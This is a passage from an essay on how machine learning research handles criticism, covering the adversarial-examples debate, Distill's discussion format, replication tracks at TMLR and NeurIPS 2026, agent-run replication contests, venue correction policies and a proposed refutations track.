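where L(*f*, *x*, *t*) is the loss of the network *f* when the desired answer is *t*. The first term pushes *f* towards the wrong answer *t*. The second keeps ten other networks, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, close to the right one. The result should exploit a peculiarity of *f* and not a pattern that all the networks have learned.

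Nakkiran then repeated the training experiment with his own alterations and with standard ones. Both kinds fooled the original network about 99% of the time. The table gives his results for one of the two size limits he set on the alterations. There were ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| | Standard alterations | Nakkiran's alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Also fool a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
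| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on them | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Agreement with the deliberately wrong labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

With his alterations, the new classifier simply learned the wrong labels, which is why it scored below chance on the correct ones.

Nakkiran also trained a network to distinguish all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The fully trained network changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of only 0.01. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust, so the weakness seems to have come from memorising the wrong labels.

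In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original authors accepted that adversarial examples can also come from bugs. They said they had never meant to claim otherwise, or to claim that the dataset was the only cause. They mainly argued that fixing the bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful but fragile features would remain. They promised to add both clarifications to the paper.

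The comment led the researchers who had made the claim to limit it clearly. However, the paper's title still states that adversarial examples are not bugs, and later readers have continued to interpret the paper that way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) introduces the theory by contrasting it with explanations that treat adversarial examples as bugs, a contrast the original researchers had rejected four years earlier.

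Schaeffer and colleagues report that Nakkiran's comment has only 2% as many citations as the original paper, and take this as a sign that Distill lacked visibility. The figure probably understates how many people know of the criticism, since some researchers may cite the whole discussion instead, and many cite the original for its datasets or theory without needing to discuss the objection. But it suggests that most people who cite the paper don't refer their readers directly to the comment.

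### Why Distill stopped

Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus in July 2021 and said it might extend it indefinitely. Several of its volunteer editors had burned out. Editors had spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams and writing in some early articles, then had to decide whether to accept work from the authors they had been mentoring. Critics also accused them of favouritism when the journal published editors' own work. The editors no longer believed that a journal was the best way to support unusual formats, because universities that valued such articles seemed to value them wherever they were published.

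The discussion format was not at fault. Distill's editors had found that reviewers put in far more effort when a paper mattered to the field and their comments counted as contributions. They suggested concentrating review on important and controversial papers. That would suit interpretability disputes, but somebody would still have to choose the papers, recruit the commenters and edit the exchange, the kind of unpaid work that had exhausted the editors.

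### Notes printed in Transformer Circuits articles

Olah went on to lead interpretability research at Anthropic, where his team publishes long articles on its own website, Transformer Circuits. Some of these articles end with comments and replications from outside researchers, an idea taken partly from Distill's discussion.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied how small networks can store more concepts than they have dimensions. In notes attached to the paper, researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reported that they had reproduced some of the experiments. They supported the main results and did not ask for corrections.

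Comments at the end of an article are harder to miss than those on Distill's separate discussion page. But Anthropic's team invites the commenters and controls the page. It had already discussed early results with several of them, and researchers who have seen a project develop are less likely to reject its premises. A hostile critic with a good argument has no right to comment there, so if an article's comments include no serious objections, that is weak evidence that none exist.

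### ICLR's blog post track

The blog post track lets critics publish reviewed work without writing a full paper. Authors submit their post through GitHub, a site for sharing code, where an automatic process turns it into a web page. Reviewers read the page and post reviews on OpenReview. ICLR's *A more open process* asks them not to look at the post's editing history, which could reveal who wrote it. The organisers also want to avoid Distill's workload, and contrast their preference for clear writing with the "100+ hours" that Distill's guidelines mentioned as a standard. If a post is accepted, its authors can present a poster at the main conference.

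Schaeffer and colleagues cite several critiques from the 2025 track, including a reassessment of the best paper at EMNLP 2024. In one about interpretability, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, Satvik Golechha and colleagues examined evidence that language models arrange related concepts in regular geometric patterns, for example with certain directions at right angles to each other. They argued that such patterns should be expected in any space with very many dimensions. In a test similar to a randomised control, they found the patterns even where the theory gave no reason for them.

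Review makes a post like this more authoritative than an ordinary blog post, and its authors can list it as a publication. But the criticised paper stays unchanged, and the track publishes critiques on its own website, so people who read the paper's PDF or visit its review page may not learn that a critique exists. The original authors can respond elsewhere, but the track, unlike Distill, does not reserve a place for their response beside the critique.

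### Forum threads as a form of review

LessWrong is a discussion site that anyone can join. Its sister site, the Alignment Forum, limits posting to approved members, but its posts also appear on LessWrong. Many interpretability researchers use both, so an author can receive informed objections within days of posting and answer them in the same thread.

A commenter on the forum post that preceded the illusion paper asked whether patching sparse autoencoder latents would be safer than patching neurons. The reply was that the illusion is most worrying when a method learns arbitrary directions, and less so when researchers go through individual latents or neurons. This clarified how far the warning extends and called for no change to the paper, but people who read only the ICLR version will not see the exchange.

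Forum authors can also correct their own posts immediately without an editor's approval, but nobody can require them to. Kantamneni and Engels, for example, retitled "Absolutely something!" and added a notice.

A comment thread amounts to expert review only if experts happen to read it. Readers vote comments up or down, so popular ones rise to the top whether or not anyone has checked them. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that arguments on blogs and social media can turn into popularity contests, where a researcher's following counts for more than the evidence. They also point out that the disputed paper has more authority than informal criticism because it has passed peer review. The paper's authors can therefore dismiss a valid objection and wait for people to lose interest.

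## Replications as publications

A replication is harder to dismiss than a forum comment because it contains new measurements. Several of the critiques and replies described so far include replications. For example, Wu and colleagues repeated the search for the name-order signal in GPT-2 Small as part of their defence of DAS. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, lets researchers publish replications as standalone papers.

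### Three ways to repeat an experiment

A replicator can rerun the original code, write new code from the paper's description, or test the claim on another model. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same paper.

Rerunning a paper's code shows whether it produces the published numbers, but also repeats any mistakes in the code. The released code of the CausalGym benchmark had swapped text positions, and anyone who reran it would probably have reproduced the published scores and reported a success. Someone who wrote new code from the paper would probably have used the correct positions. The new scores would have contradicted some of the published ones, but DAS would still have come first, as it did when Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code.

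New code can also give a different result for reasons unrelated to the claim, since few papers describe every choice their authors made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a neuroscience study in which research groups got different results from the same data and question. Interpretability experiments have several stages, from loading the model and recording activations to intervening and scoring the output, and most software libraries focus on only some of them. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that joins the stages into one pipeline, and uses it to reproduce two established studies. Shared software saves replicators work but makes their results less independent, because a bug could affect both the original and the replication.

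Researchers can test how far a claim extends by trying it on another model. Arad and colleagues found that choosing latents by their output score improved steering on Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues found no such improvement on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, but their set-up differed in other ways too. To learn which difference mattered, a replicator would have to reproduce the first result and then change one thing at a time.

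Someone replicating a claim about a mechanism also has to decide what would count as finding it again. Two attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small help to signal the order of the names. Another model may have heads that do the same job in a different layer, or may spread the job over more heads. A replicator who looks only in the corresponding layer could then report a failure, while one who looks for the same function would report a success. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) addresses when such findings should carry over from one model to another.

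### From ICLR 2018 to NeurIPS 2026

Joelle Pineau launched the reproducibility challenge at ICLR 2018, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026). In the first three editions, participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. University teachers also used the challenge in their courses, and the whole curriculum of the FACT AI course at the University of Amsterdam was based on it.

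Replications score poorly on novelty, the field's usual measure of merit, so the organisers looked for ways to reward them. They published early editions through ReScience, a journal for replications across computational science. In October 2023 they partnered with TMLR to publish the papers in a machine learning journal. They also arranged for replications to appear as posters at NeurIPS in 2022 and 2023, and held their own conference at Princeton University in 2025.

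They also now look for replications that test specific claims, try them in new settings and explain where the claims fail, instead of judging a paper as simply reproducible or not. They say a careful replication that fails to reproduce a result is as valuable as one that confirms it.

### How a replication reaches the conference

NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* sets out the procedure for 2026:

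1. **Acceptance at TMLR.** At least three reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested. TMLR must accept the paper as it stands or with minor revisions.
2. **Certification.** TMLR awards its Reproducibility Certification to papers whose main purpose is to reproduce published work. Reviewers recommend it, an action editor nominates the paper, and at least one editor-in-chief has to approve.
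3. **Suitability check.** The MLRC committee reads the paper briefly, mainly to see whether it fits the track. It does not repeat the peer review.
4. **Presentation.** The authors present in person in Sydney, where the track has its own day on 10 December.

The track's papers do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings because TMLR has already published them, so a replication of a NeurIPS paper appears in a different publication from the paper it tests. The track runs only in Sydney, although NeurIPS also meets in Atlanta and Paris this year.

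The certification is a less precise label than its definition suggests. TMLR requires "significant added value" beyond simple verification, such as new baselines or analysis. But its weekly digests for May 2026 also list certifications for a survey of robotics models, a new framework for unlearning and a study of planning with world models. These papers may contain a good deal of replication, though readers would hardly expect it from their titles. Counting certified papers would therefore probably overstate how many replications TMLR publishes.

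### Four papers out of sixteen

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, four of which appear from their titles to be about interpretability. Two of these retest ways of interpreting CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One method is a hierarchical sparse autoencoder, and the other fine-tunes CLIP to make it easier to interpret. A broader definition of interpretability could add a fifth paper, on B2T, which describes an image classifier's biases in keywords.

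The other two both test *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025). The non-linear function in an ordinary MLP makes it hard to tell from the weights alone what the layer does. A bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums of its input instead. If the weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the hidden number is

(*x*₁ + *x*₂)(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *x*₁² − *x*₂²

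A researcher can see from this formula that the number is positive whenever *x*₁ is larger in magnitude than *x*₂, without running the network on any data.

Rerunning the code on the original networks would check this kind of analysis. Training new bilinear networks from different random starting values would check whether they learn similar patterns. Neither would show that the method works on ordinary MLPs, because the algebra depends on the multiplication in bilinear networks. One of the two replications, by Itay Erlich, May Ben Zion and Jacob Shashoua, won an Outstanding Paper Award.

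None of the 16 titles refers to subspace patching, AxBench or the comparison of latents with linear probes. Replicators choose what to study, and nobody assigns them the disputed papers. The track also misses some relevant work that TMLR authors present elsewhere. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies how the choice of inputs and evaluation affects the search for circuits, but NeurIPS lists it in its separate journal track, and authors may not present a paper in both tracks.

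### Claims from before 2025

The call covers claims published at leading conferences and journals from 2025 onwards. Replications of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (ICLR 2024), *Attention is not Explanation* and the original work on editing facts in GPT therefore seem to fall outside the track. AxBench and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, both from ICML 2025, are recent enough.

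The limit appears to apply to the conference date, since Pearce and colleagues had posted their preprint in October 2024. The committee may also not apply it strictly, since two accepted papers retest B2T and XFeat (an image-matching method), which both appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024. Someone replicating the subspace patching paper might therefore have had a chance of acceptance, but could not have relied on it.

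The limit affects only the presentation. TMLR has no such cut-off, so it could publish and certify the replication. A greater obstacle is its policy against papers that "merely re-implement an idea that has already been reproduced before". Wu and colleagues had already obtained nearly the same interchange accuracies as Makelov and colleagues, so a third run would add little. A more useful study would train directions on many pairs of facts and test them on new pairs, which neither group had done.

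Two teams can replicate the same paper under the policy, as the two studies of bilinear MLPs show. But the requirements make it harder to reward studies that only confirm earlier results. NeurIPS welcomes "positive confirmations of prior results", yet a team that carefully reran an experiment and got the same numbers might not earn the certification it would need to enter the track.

The dates for the replication itself are also unclear. According to the call, TMLR must have accepted it between 20 June 2025 and 30 September 2026. According to NeurIPS's announcement, it must have been submitted in that period. A replication submitted in May 2025 and accepted that July would qualify under the call but not under the announcement.

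### The same result with a different meaning

TMLR also publishes papers that reproduce a result and then dispute its interpretation.

In *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Wiegman and colleagues (2025) re-examined work by Ortu and colleagues (2024) on what a language model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. Given "The Colosseum is in Paris. The Colosseum is in", for instance, the model can copy "Paris" from the prompt or recall "Rome". Ortu and colleagues had identified attention heads that specialise in recalling the fact.

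Wiegman and colleagues found that boosting several of the heads involved in factual recall at once could raise factual accuracy by more than their separate effects combined. Suppressing the heads that copy from the prompt raised it further. Experiments on one head at a time would miss this kind of interaction, a limitation that Kadu and colleagues had described for activation patching.

But Wiegman and colleagues concluded that the specialised heads act as "copy regulators", which make the model less likely to copy a false statement and more likely to copy a true one. Boosting such a head would make "Rome" more likely in the example above even if the head did not recall the fact. A prompt that names no city, such as "The Colosseum is in", should distinguish the two accounts. A head that recalls the fact should still promote "Rome", while one that only regulates copying should not, because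 the prompt contains no answer to copy. The difference matters to anyone looking for where the model stores the fact, because a copy regulator would not store it.

The certification rules suit this kind of paper, because a new interpretation backed by further experiments is the sort of added value TMLR asks for. The NeurIPS track also accepts open criticism. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, a critical analysis of a method for choosing a language model's next word, won another of the track's Outstanding Paper Awards. Its first two authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Joshua Kazdan, had led the proposal for a separate refutations track.

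A critique that depends mainly on argument is less suited to publication as a replication. TMLR could have considered Wu and colleagues' reply to the illusion paper as an ordinary submission, but probably not for the certification, because the reply's main purpose was not replication. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that an explanation need not be exclusive would not have qualified for the track without the experiments that accompanied it.

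The criticised authors have no guaranteed right to reply. TMLR makes a submission public once its reviewers are in place, so the original authors can read a replication before the decision. They can also volunteer to review it, as any member of the public can, but the action editor decides whether to accept the offer. Neither TMLR's editorial policies nor the NeurIPS call requires replicators to contact the original authors or sets aside space for a reply, as Distill did.

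### Replication by AI agents

AI agents (language models that can run code and work through a task on their own) may greatly reduce the time replications take. The track's Best Paper Award went to Iversen, Nasri and colleagues for *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. Their system, AuditOwl, compares a paper's claims with its code. They ran it on 100 randomly chosen papers from the main track of NeurIPS 2025, which covers machine learning in general.

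NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, only to provide some reasonable way to reproduce their results. Authors report on this themselves in a checklist, and Iversen and colleagues say hardly anyone verifies the answers. They could retrieve code for 87 of the 100 papers they examined. The system they used to trace results to code found the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of papers. It reported 609 discrepancies, 388 of them of medium or high severity. In most cases, code was missing or did something different from what the paper described.

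Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and 10% to be incorrect or trivial. These figures measure the system's false alarms, not the errors it missed. Such a system could in principle catch a bug like the one in CausalGym. It would help less when a probe works as described but does not support the paper's conclusion.

A larger effort did include interpretability papers in its scope. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, and the website AlphaXiv ran a contest to replicate ICML 2026 papers with coding agents. The agents' instructions, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, set the goal of testing every paper's main claims, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and Chanin's audit of autoencoder benchmarks were eligible.

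Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

The 51% figure overstates the result, because the organisers extracted about 16 claims per paper and needed only one for a paper to count. A "falsified" claim also doesn't necessarily mean that the paper is wrong, since an agent may have made a mistake or run a smaller experiment. Retraining the 12 autoencoders in the main comparison of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* would take about six days on one graphics processor, nearly a third of the contest's duration. A team that trained smaller autoencoders to save time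 would have tested a different claim.

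## Corrections, retractions and the proposal for a refutations track

Some errors are small enough to confirm without a replication. In the ICLR version of the illusion paper, the caption to the main results table describes a higher score as a less successful patch, while the text defines a higher score as a more successful one. Correcting this would take one line, but venues differ in whether a reader could get it corrected.

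### One wrong caption

The caption correctly describes the share of the logit difference that remains after a patch, which would be 100% for a patch with no effect. But the table gives the share that each patch removes, which is 46.7% for the MLP direction and −8% for the whole MLP. On the caption's measure, those scores would be 53.3% and 108%. Makelov and colleagues probably switched measures and forgot to update the caption. A careful reader could notice the error from the next column, which gives interchange accuracy. The residual-stream direction has the highest accuracy in the table, 74.8%, but according to the caption its score of 140.7% makes it the least successful patch.

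Makelov and colleagues' longer preprint has the correct wording, and a footnote on the first page of the ICLR paper links to it. The preprint is on arXiv, where authors can post a new version at any time and older versions stay available. The error remains only in the conference paper, the version of record.

The ICLR proceedings site has a "Report an Issue" link. The site tells authors to use it for name changes, but doesn't say who would handle a factual error or whether they would replace a PDF. ICLR's 2027 guidelines describe no way to correct a paper after the final version, and authors can withdraw a paper only until the decision. A reader who notices the wrong caption can try the link or write to Makelov and colleagues, who could raise it with the organisers.

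### Who can change a published paper

The table shows how the same correction would work at other venues.

| Venue | Who can ask | Who decides | What readers would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | The authors | The authors | A new version beside the old ones |
| ICLR | Anyone, through the issue link | Not stated | Not stated |
| NeurIPS | The authors, for a short time after the conference | Not stated | The changed paper |
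| ICML | Anyone who has the editors' permission | The editors of that year's proceedings | The changed paper |
| TMLR | The authors | The editors-in-chief | The changed paper, a public comment and all earlier versions |
| ACL Anthology | In practice, the authors | The Anthology's staff | Both versions and a summary of the changes |

After the short period for minor changes, a NeurIPS paper is more likely to have its publication status revoked than to be corrected. Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), the conference can revoke that status if the authors broke its code of ethics, which it can investigate even after publication, or if no author registered and presented the paper in person. The handbook's rules on publishing accepted papers include no similar provision for a result that turns out to be wrong.

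A separate policy, NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), covers falsified results and collusion. The programme chairs investigate and recommend a sanction, the board votes on it, and the accused can appeal. The listed sanctions all apply to people and include warnings, bans and reports to employers. The policy does not list retraction of the paper, though the board may take "other action(s)".

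In 2025, ICML told authors that they could no longer withdraw an accepted paper after the deadline for the final version, but could still retract it. ICML has also required authors who find a significant error before publication to tell the programme chairs and then correct or retract the paper. ICML has since replaced its *Publication Ethics* with separate pages on research and peer review, so the current wording may differ.

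After publication, ICML authors deal with Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), which publishes the conference's papers. According to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone with a GitHub account can propose a fix for a typo in a paper's web listing. Changing the PDF requires permission from the volume's editors, and the person requesting the change must explain how they got that permission.

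On GitHub, for example, a user called aterenin submitted an erratum for an error much like the wrong caption. A table in the paper labelled root-mean-square errors as mean squared errors, and its values were too small by a factor of √75, or about 8.7. The mistake affected every method equally, so the comparison between them still held. A member of the PMLR team replied that the decision was up to the proceedings editors, asked whether aterenin had permission from either of them, and later asked again. An author who wants to correct a paper may therefore have to contact the editors of a past conference's proceedings.

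TMLR is a journal, so it has permanent editors who can handle requests to change a published paper. Authors write to the editors-in-chief, describe the change and explain why they did not make it before publication. The editors-in-chief can ask the action editor who handled the paper whether the change is correct, whether it belongs in a new paper, or whether the old one should be retracted. Authors list significant changes at the end of the paper under "Post-Publication Changes".

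Authors can also request a retraction. The editors-in-chief then review the authors' statement and contact all the co-authors. The editors can retract a paper on their own initiative too, so a reader who finds a serious mistake can write to them as well as to the authors, although TMLR does not describe a formal procedure for complaints about honest errors.

**The ACL Anthology.** This website hosts the proceedings of NAACL, EMNLP and other conferences on language processing, including both 2019 papers on attention. Its rules, *Requesting Corrections* (2025), distinguish four procedures:

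- An erratum is a short note to be read alongside the original paper.
- A revision is a corrected paper to be read in place of the original. It has a mark on its front page, and its authors supply a summary of the changes.
- A retraction is for serious errors that drastically affect the findings and cannot be repaired. The staff print "RETRACTED" on every page, cross out the title in the listings and remove the paper from its authors' pages.
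- A removal is for cases such as plagiarism or fraud. The organisation responsible for the paper has to request it, and the staff take the PDF offline.

The staff try to process errata and revisions within four weeks. They keep the original available and link the two versions, but they cannot correct the PDF of the complete proceedings or control what search engines show.

These rules would cover several of the problems in the interpretability disputes. Jain and Wallace updated their preprint after NAACL, and under the current rules they could submit the changes as a revision of the conference paper too. Arad and colleagues could correct the 90.7% in their EMNLP paper to 86.7%. But somebody has to supply the corrected PDF, so a critic still needs the authors' help.

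### Mistakes and disagreements

In the disputes over attention, patching and autoencoders, authors revised preprints, changed titles and, in one case, added a notice to a forum post, but none of these steps amended a published paper.

Formal correction would have been the wrong remedy for much of the criticism. Wu and colleagues, for instance, accepted the measurements in the illusion paper but objected to calling the result an illusion. An editor could hardly retract the paper over that disagreement, and its authors would have had to agree that they were wrong before issuing an erratum.

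Authors who change their minds may want more space than an erratum allows. In 2020, ML Retrospectives, hosted at ICML and NeurIPS, invited researchers to write about their own earlier papers and correct mistakes in them. When authors stand by a disputed claim, readers need to see the objection and the answer together, which the proposed refutations track is meant to make possible.

### The argument for a separate track

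In a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with peer review and the same prestige as the main conference.

**Conferences accept flawed papers and sometimes give them awards.** A paper that won an outstanding paper award at ICML 2022 claimed that a method for condensing datasets could be used to train private models. Critics replied that the method protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that one assumption in the proof was stronger than the result. In the example closest to interpretability, papers in *Nature* and at NeurIPS reported that networks trained to keep track of their position naturally develop representations like those in mammals' brains. Schaeffer and others later argued that the researchers had built these representations in through subtle design choices.

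Schaeffer and colleagues did not choose their examples neutrally, since in three of the five main ones the critics include people who signed the position paper. But the premise requires only that such cases occur, even if they are uncommon.

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the largest conferences have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper and no procedure for attaching a correction, and that no one can make the authors withdraw it. This is slightly too strong, since PMLR accepts errata, ICML has a retraction policy and NeurIPS can revoke a paper's status. But these procedures mostly depend on the authors' cooperation or on misconduct, so the claim is much more convincing for an honest error that the authors do not accept.

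**Better reviewing will not solve the problem.** Reviewers are unpaid and short of time. Conferences may give the best reviewers free registration and reject papers submitted by the worst, though Schaeffer and colleagues say that conferences rarely enforce this. ICLR has since tightened its rules. For 2027, anyone with three or more submissions has to review at least six papers, and nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions.

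Machine learning conferences accept so many papers that even good reviewing would leave many errors. For its 2026 conference, ICLR received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers and accepted 5,355 papers (ICLR, 2026). If only 1% of the accepted papers had a serious flaw, that would be about 54 papers.

Informal criticism is too weak. Some critics say nothing, and others post comments that few people see or argue on social media, where nobody has to check the evidence. Criticism can also arrive late. A 2021 study re-examined prominent papers on deep reinforcement learning, some of them six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements they had seemed. By then the field had lost time and money building on them.

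These premises make a good case for doing something, but they don't show that a new track is necessary. Conferences could appoint a permanent corrections editor, or adopt rules like those of the ACL Anthology. A track has the advantage of not needing the criticised authors' consent, but it would only publish a second paper and leave the first unchanged. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want the conference to link the original paper to the critique, as journals do with errata. A conference could also add such links for critiques in its main track.

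### What the track would accept

Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about something substantial, and how much it changes the field's understanding. They should reject submissions that only dispute credit or pick at details. A correction to the wrong caption in the illusion paper would not qualify, so the track could not replace a procedure for errata. One of the proposal's own examples might not qualify either, because it is largely a complaint about credit. Francesco Orabona, who signed the proposal, had objected that the main contribution of a prize-winning ICML 2023 paper was already eight years old.

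Schaeffer and colleagues avoided the name "Reproducibility" for their proposed track because a result can be reproducible and technically correct while its interpretation is misleading. This concern fits interpretability well. For example, Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted many of the measurements in "Attention is not Explanation" but disputed the conclusions drawn from them.

A critic also needs a definite claim to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote Nicholas Carlini's complaint that InstaHide's inventors called their method for protecting training data "private" without defining the word, so nobody could prove them wrong. Claims that a network "uses" or "represents" something can have the same weakness. A refutations track would not fix this, but reviewers could ask critics to state exactly which claim they are testing.

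Schaeffer and colleagues give two practical reasons for reviewing critiques separately. Reviewers may need to check that the criticised authors know of the objections and have had a chance to respond. Anonymous review may also be impossible when the evidence includes a public exchange between the two sides. They compare the proposal to the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021, when it decided that the main track gave people too little incentive to publish such work.

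### Objections and answers

One objection to a refutations track is that main tracks already publish critiques. The study of reinforcement learning even won an award. The record in interpretability supports this objection, since NAACL published Jain and Wallace, ICLR published the illusion paper and ICML published AxBench. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that critiques fare worse in review, because many reviewers don't care about the paper under attack and a few have ties to its authors. They cite Andreas Kirsch, who submitted a critical paper to TMLR because it invites reproducibility studies, and still had to push back forcefully against indifferent reviewers.

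This is an anecdote, and they give no acceptance rates for critiques or other papers. In interpretability, publishing a reply seems to be harder than publishing a critique. Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS, for example, seems to have remained a preprint. The proposed track would be open to responses as well as criticisms, so it might have published that reply.

**The track would encourage hostility.** Critics might submit trivial complaints or personal attacks, or organise campaigns against highly cited authors. Schaeffer and colleagues rely on their review criteria to prevent this, and want the criticised authors to be able to respond. But under one of these criteria, reviewers would give more credit for criticising influential work, which could make the problem worse by giving critics a reason to target the most cited authors.

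Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that refutations can be wrong too, and propose strict standards and possibly several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers. They think the criticised paper's authors should probably take part in some special role, but leave open whether those authors would only comment or would have a say in the decision. The role should be limited to commenting, because Schaeffer and colleagues themselves warn that reviewers with ties to a criticised paper may oppose the critique.

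This answer is also in tension with the rest of the argument. Schaeffer and colleagues say that a few weeks of peer review cannot reliably catch deep flaws, but they would use peer review to catch flaws in refutations. They point out that critics could spend much longer on a paper than its original reviewers did. That should produce better critiques, but reviewers would have no extra time to check them. The best safeguard is probably the criticised authors, who know the work well and have a strong incentive to look for mistakes in the refutation.

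### The sample refutation

To illustrate their proposal, Schaeffer and colleagues released a critique of one of the few papers that ICLR 2025 had selected for a talk. That paper, by Nguyen and colleagues, presented min-p, a rule for choosing a language model's next word. The rule discards every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely word's. If the most likely word has a probability of 0.5 and the fraction is 0.1, only words with a probability of at least 0.05 remain. Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p made the model's text both better and more varied.

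The critique, "Min-p, Max Exaggeration", uses evidence from the original paper and new experiments with its code. Schaeffer and his co-authors argue that the original study left out some of the human ratings and used the wrong statistical tests. On standard benchmarks, min-p had no advantage once they tuned the older methods as much as min-p. They conclude that the evidence does not support the original paper's central claim.

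Nguyen and colleagues responded by removing figures on how many software projects used min-p and running a new human evaluation, which the critics thought also failed to show a benefit. The critique led to these changes without a refutations track, but readers have to compare versions of the paper and follow both sides to find out what changed and why.

### What the conferences have adopted

A NeurIPS 2025 panel, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*, discussed the proposal for a refutations track and two other position papers. One was about the large number of AI-written survey papers, and the other was about whether NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy.

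The reproducibility track that NeurIPS added for 2026 is narrower than the proposed refutations track, because reproducibility must be the central focus of every paper. The call also does not mention linking from the criticised paper to the critique. Refutations that rest on repeated experiments would still fit, since NeurIPS welcomes failures to reproduce a result. A critique that mainly disputed a definition, as Wu and colleagues' reply did, would fit much less well.

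Researchers submitting to the NeurIPS main track can now also choose "Negative Results" as their contribution type. Reviewers get separate guidelines for these papers, with a warning that the bar is high. The category could include a study showing that sparse autoencoders fail at some task. It is not specifically for criticism of published work, since it could also include a paper about the failure of its authors' own idea.

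Neither ICLR nor ICML appears to have announced a refutations track. ICLR does not mention one in its 2027 author guidelines, and the ICML website lists 2026 calls for position papers, workshops and tutorials, but apparently none for refutations.
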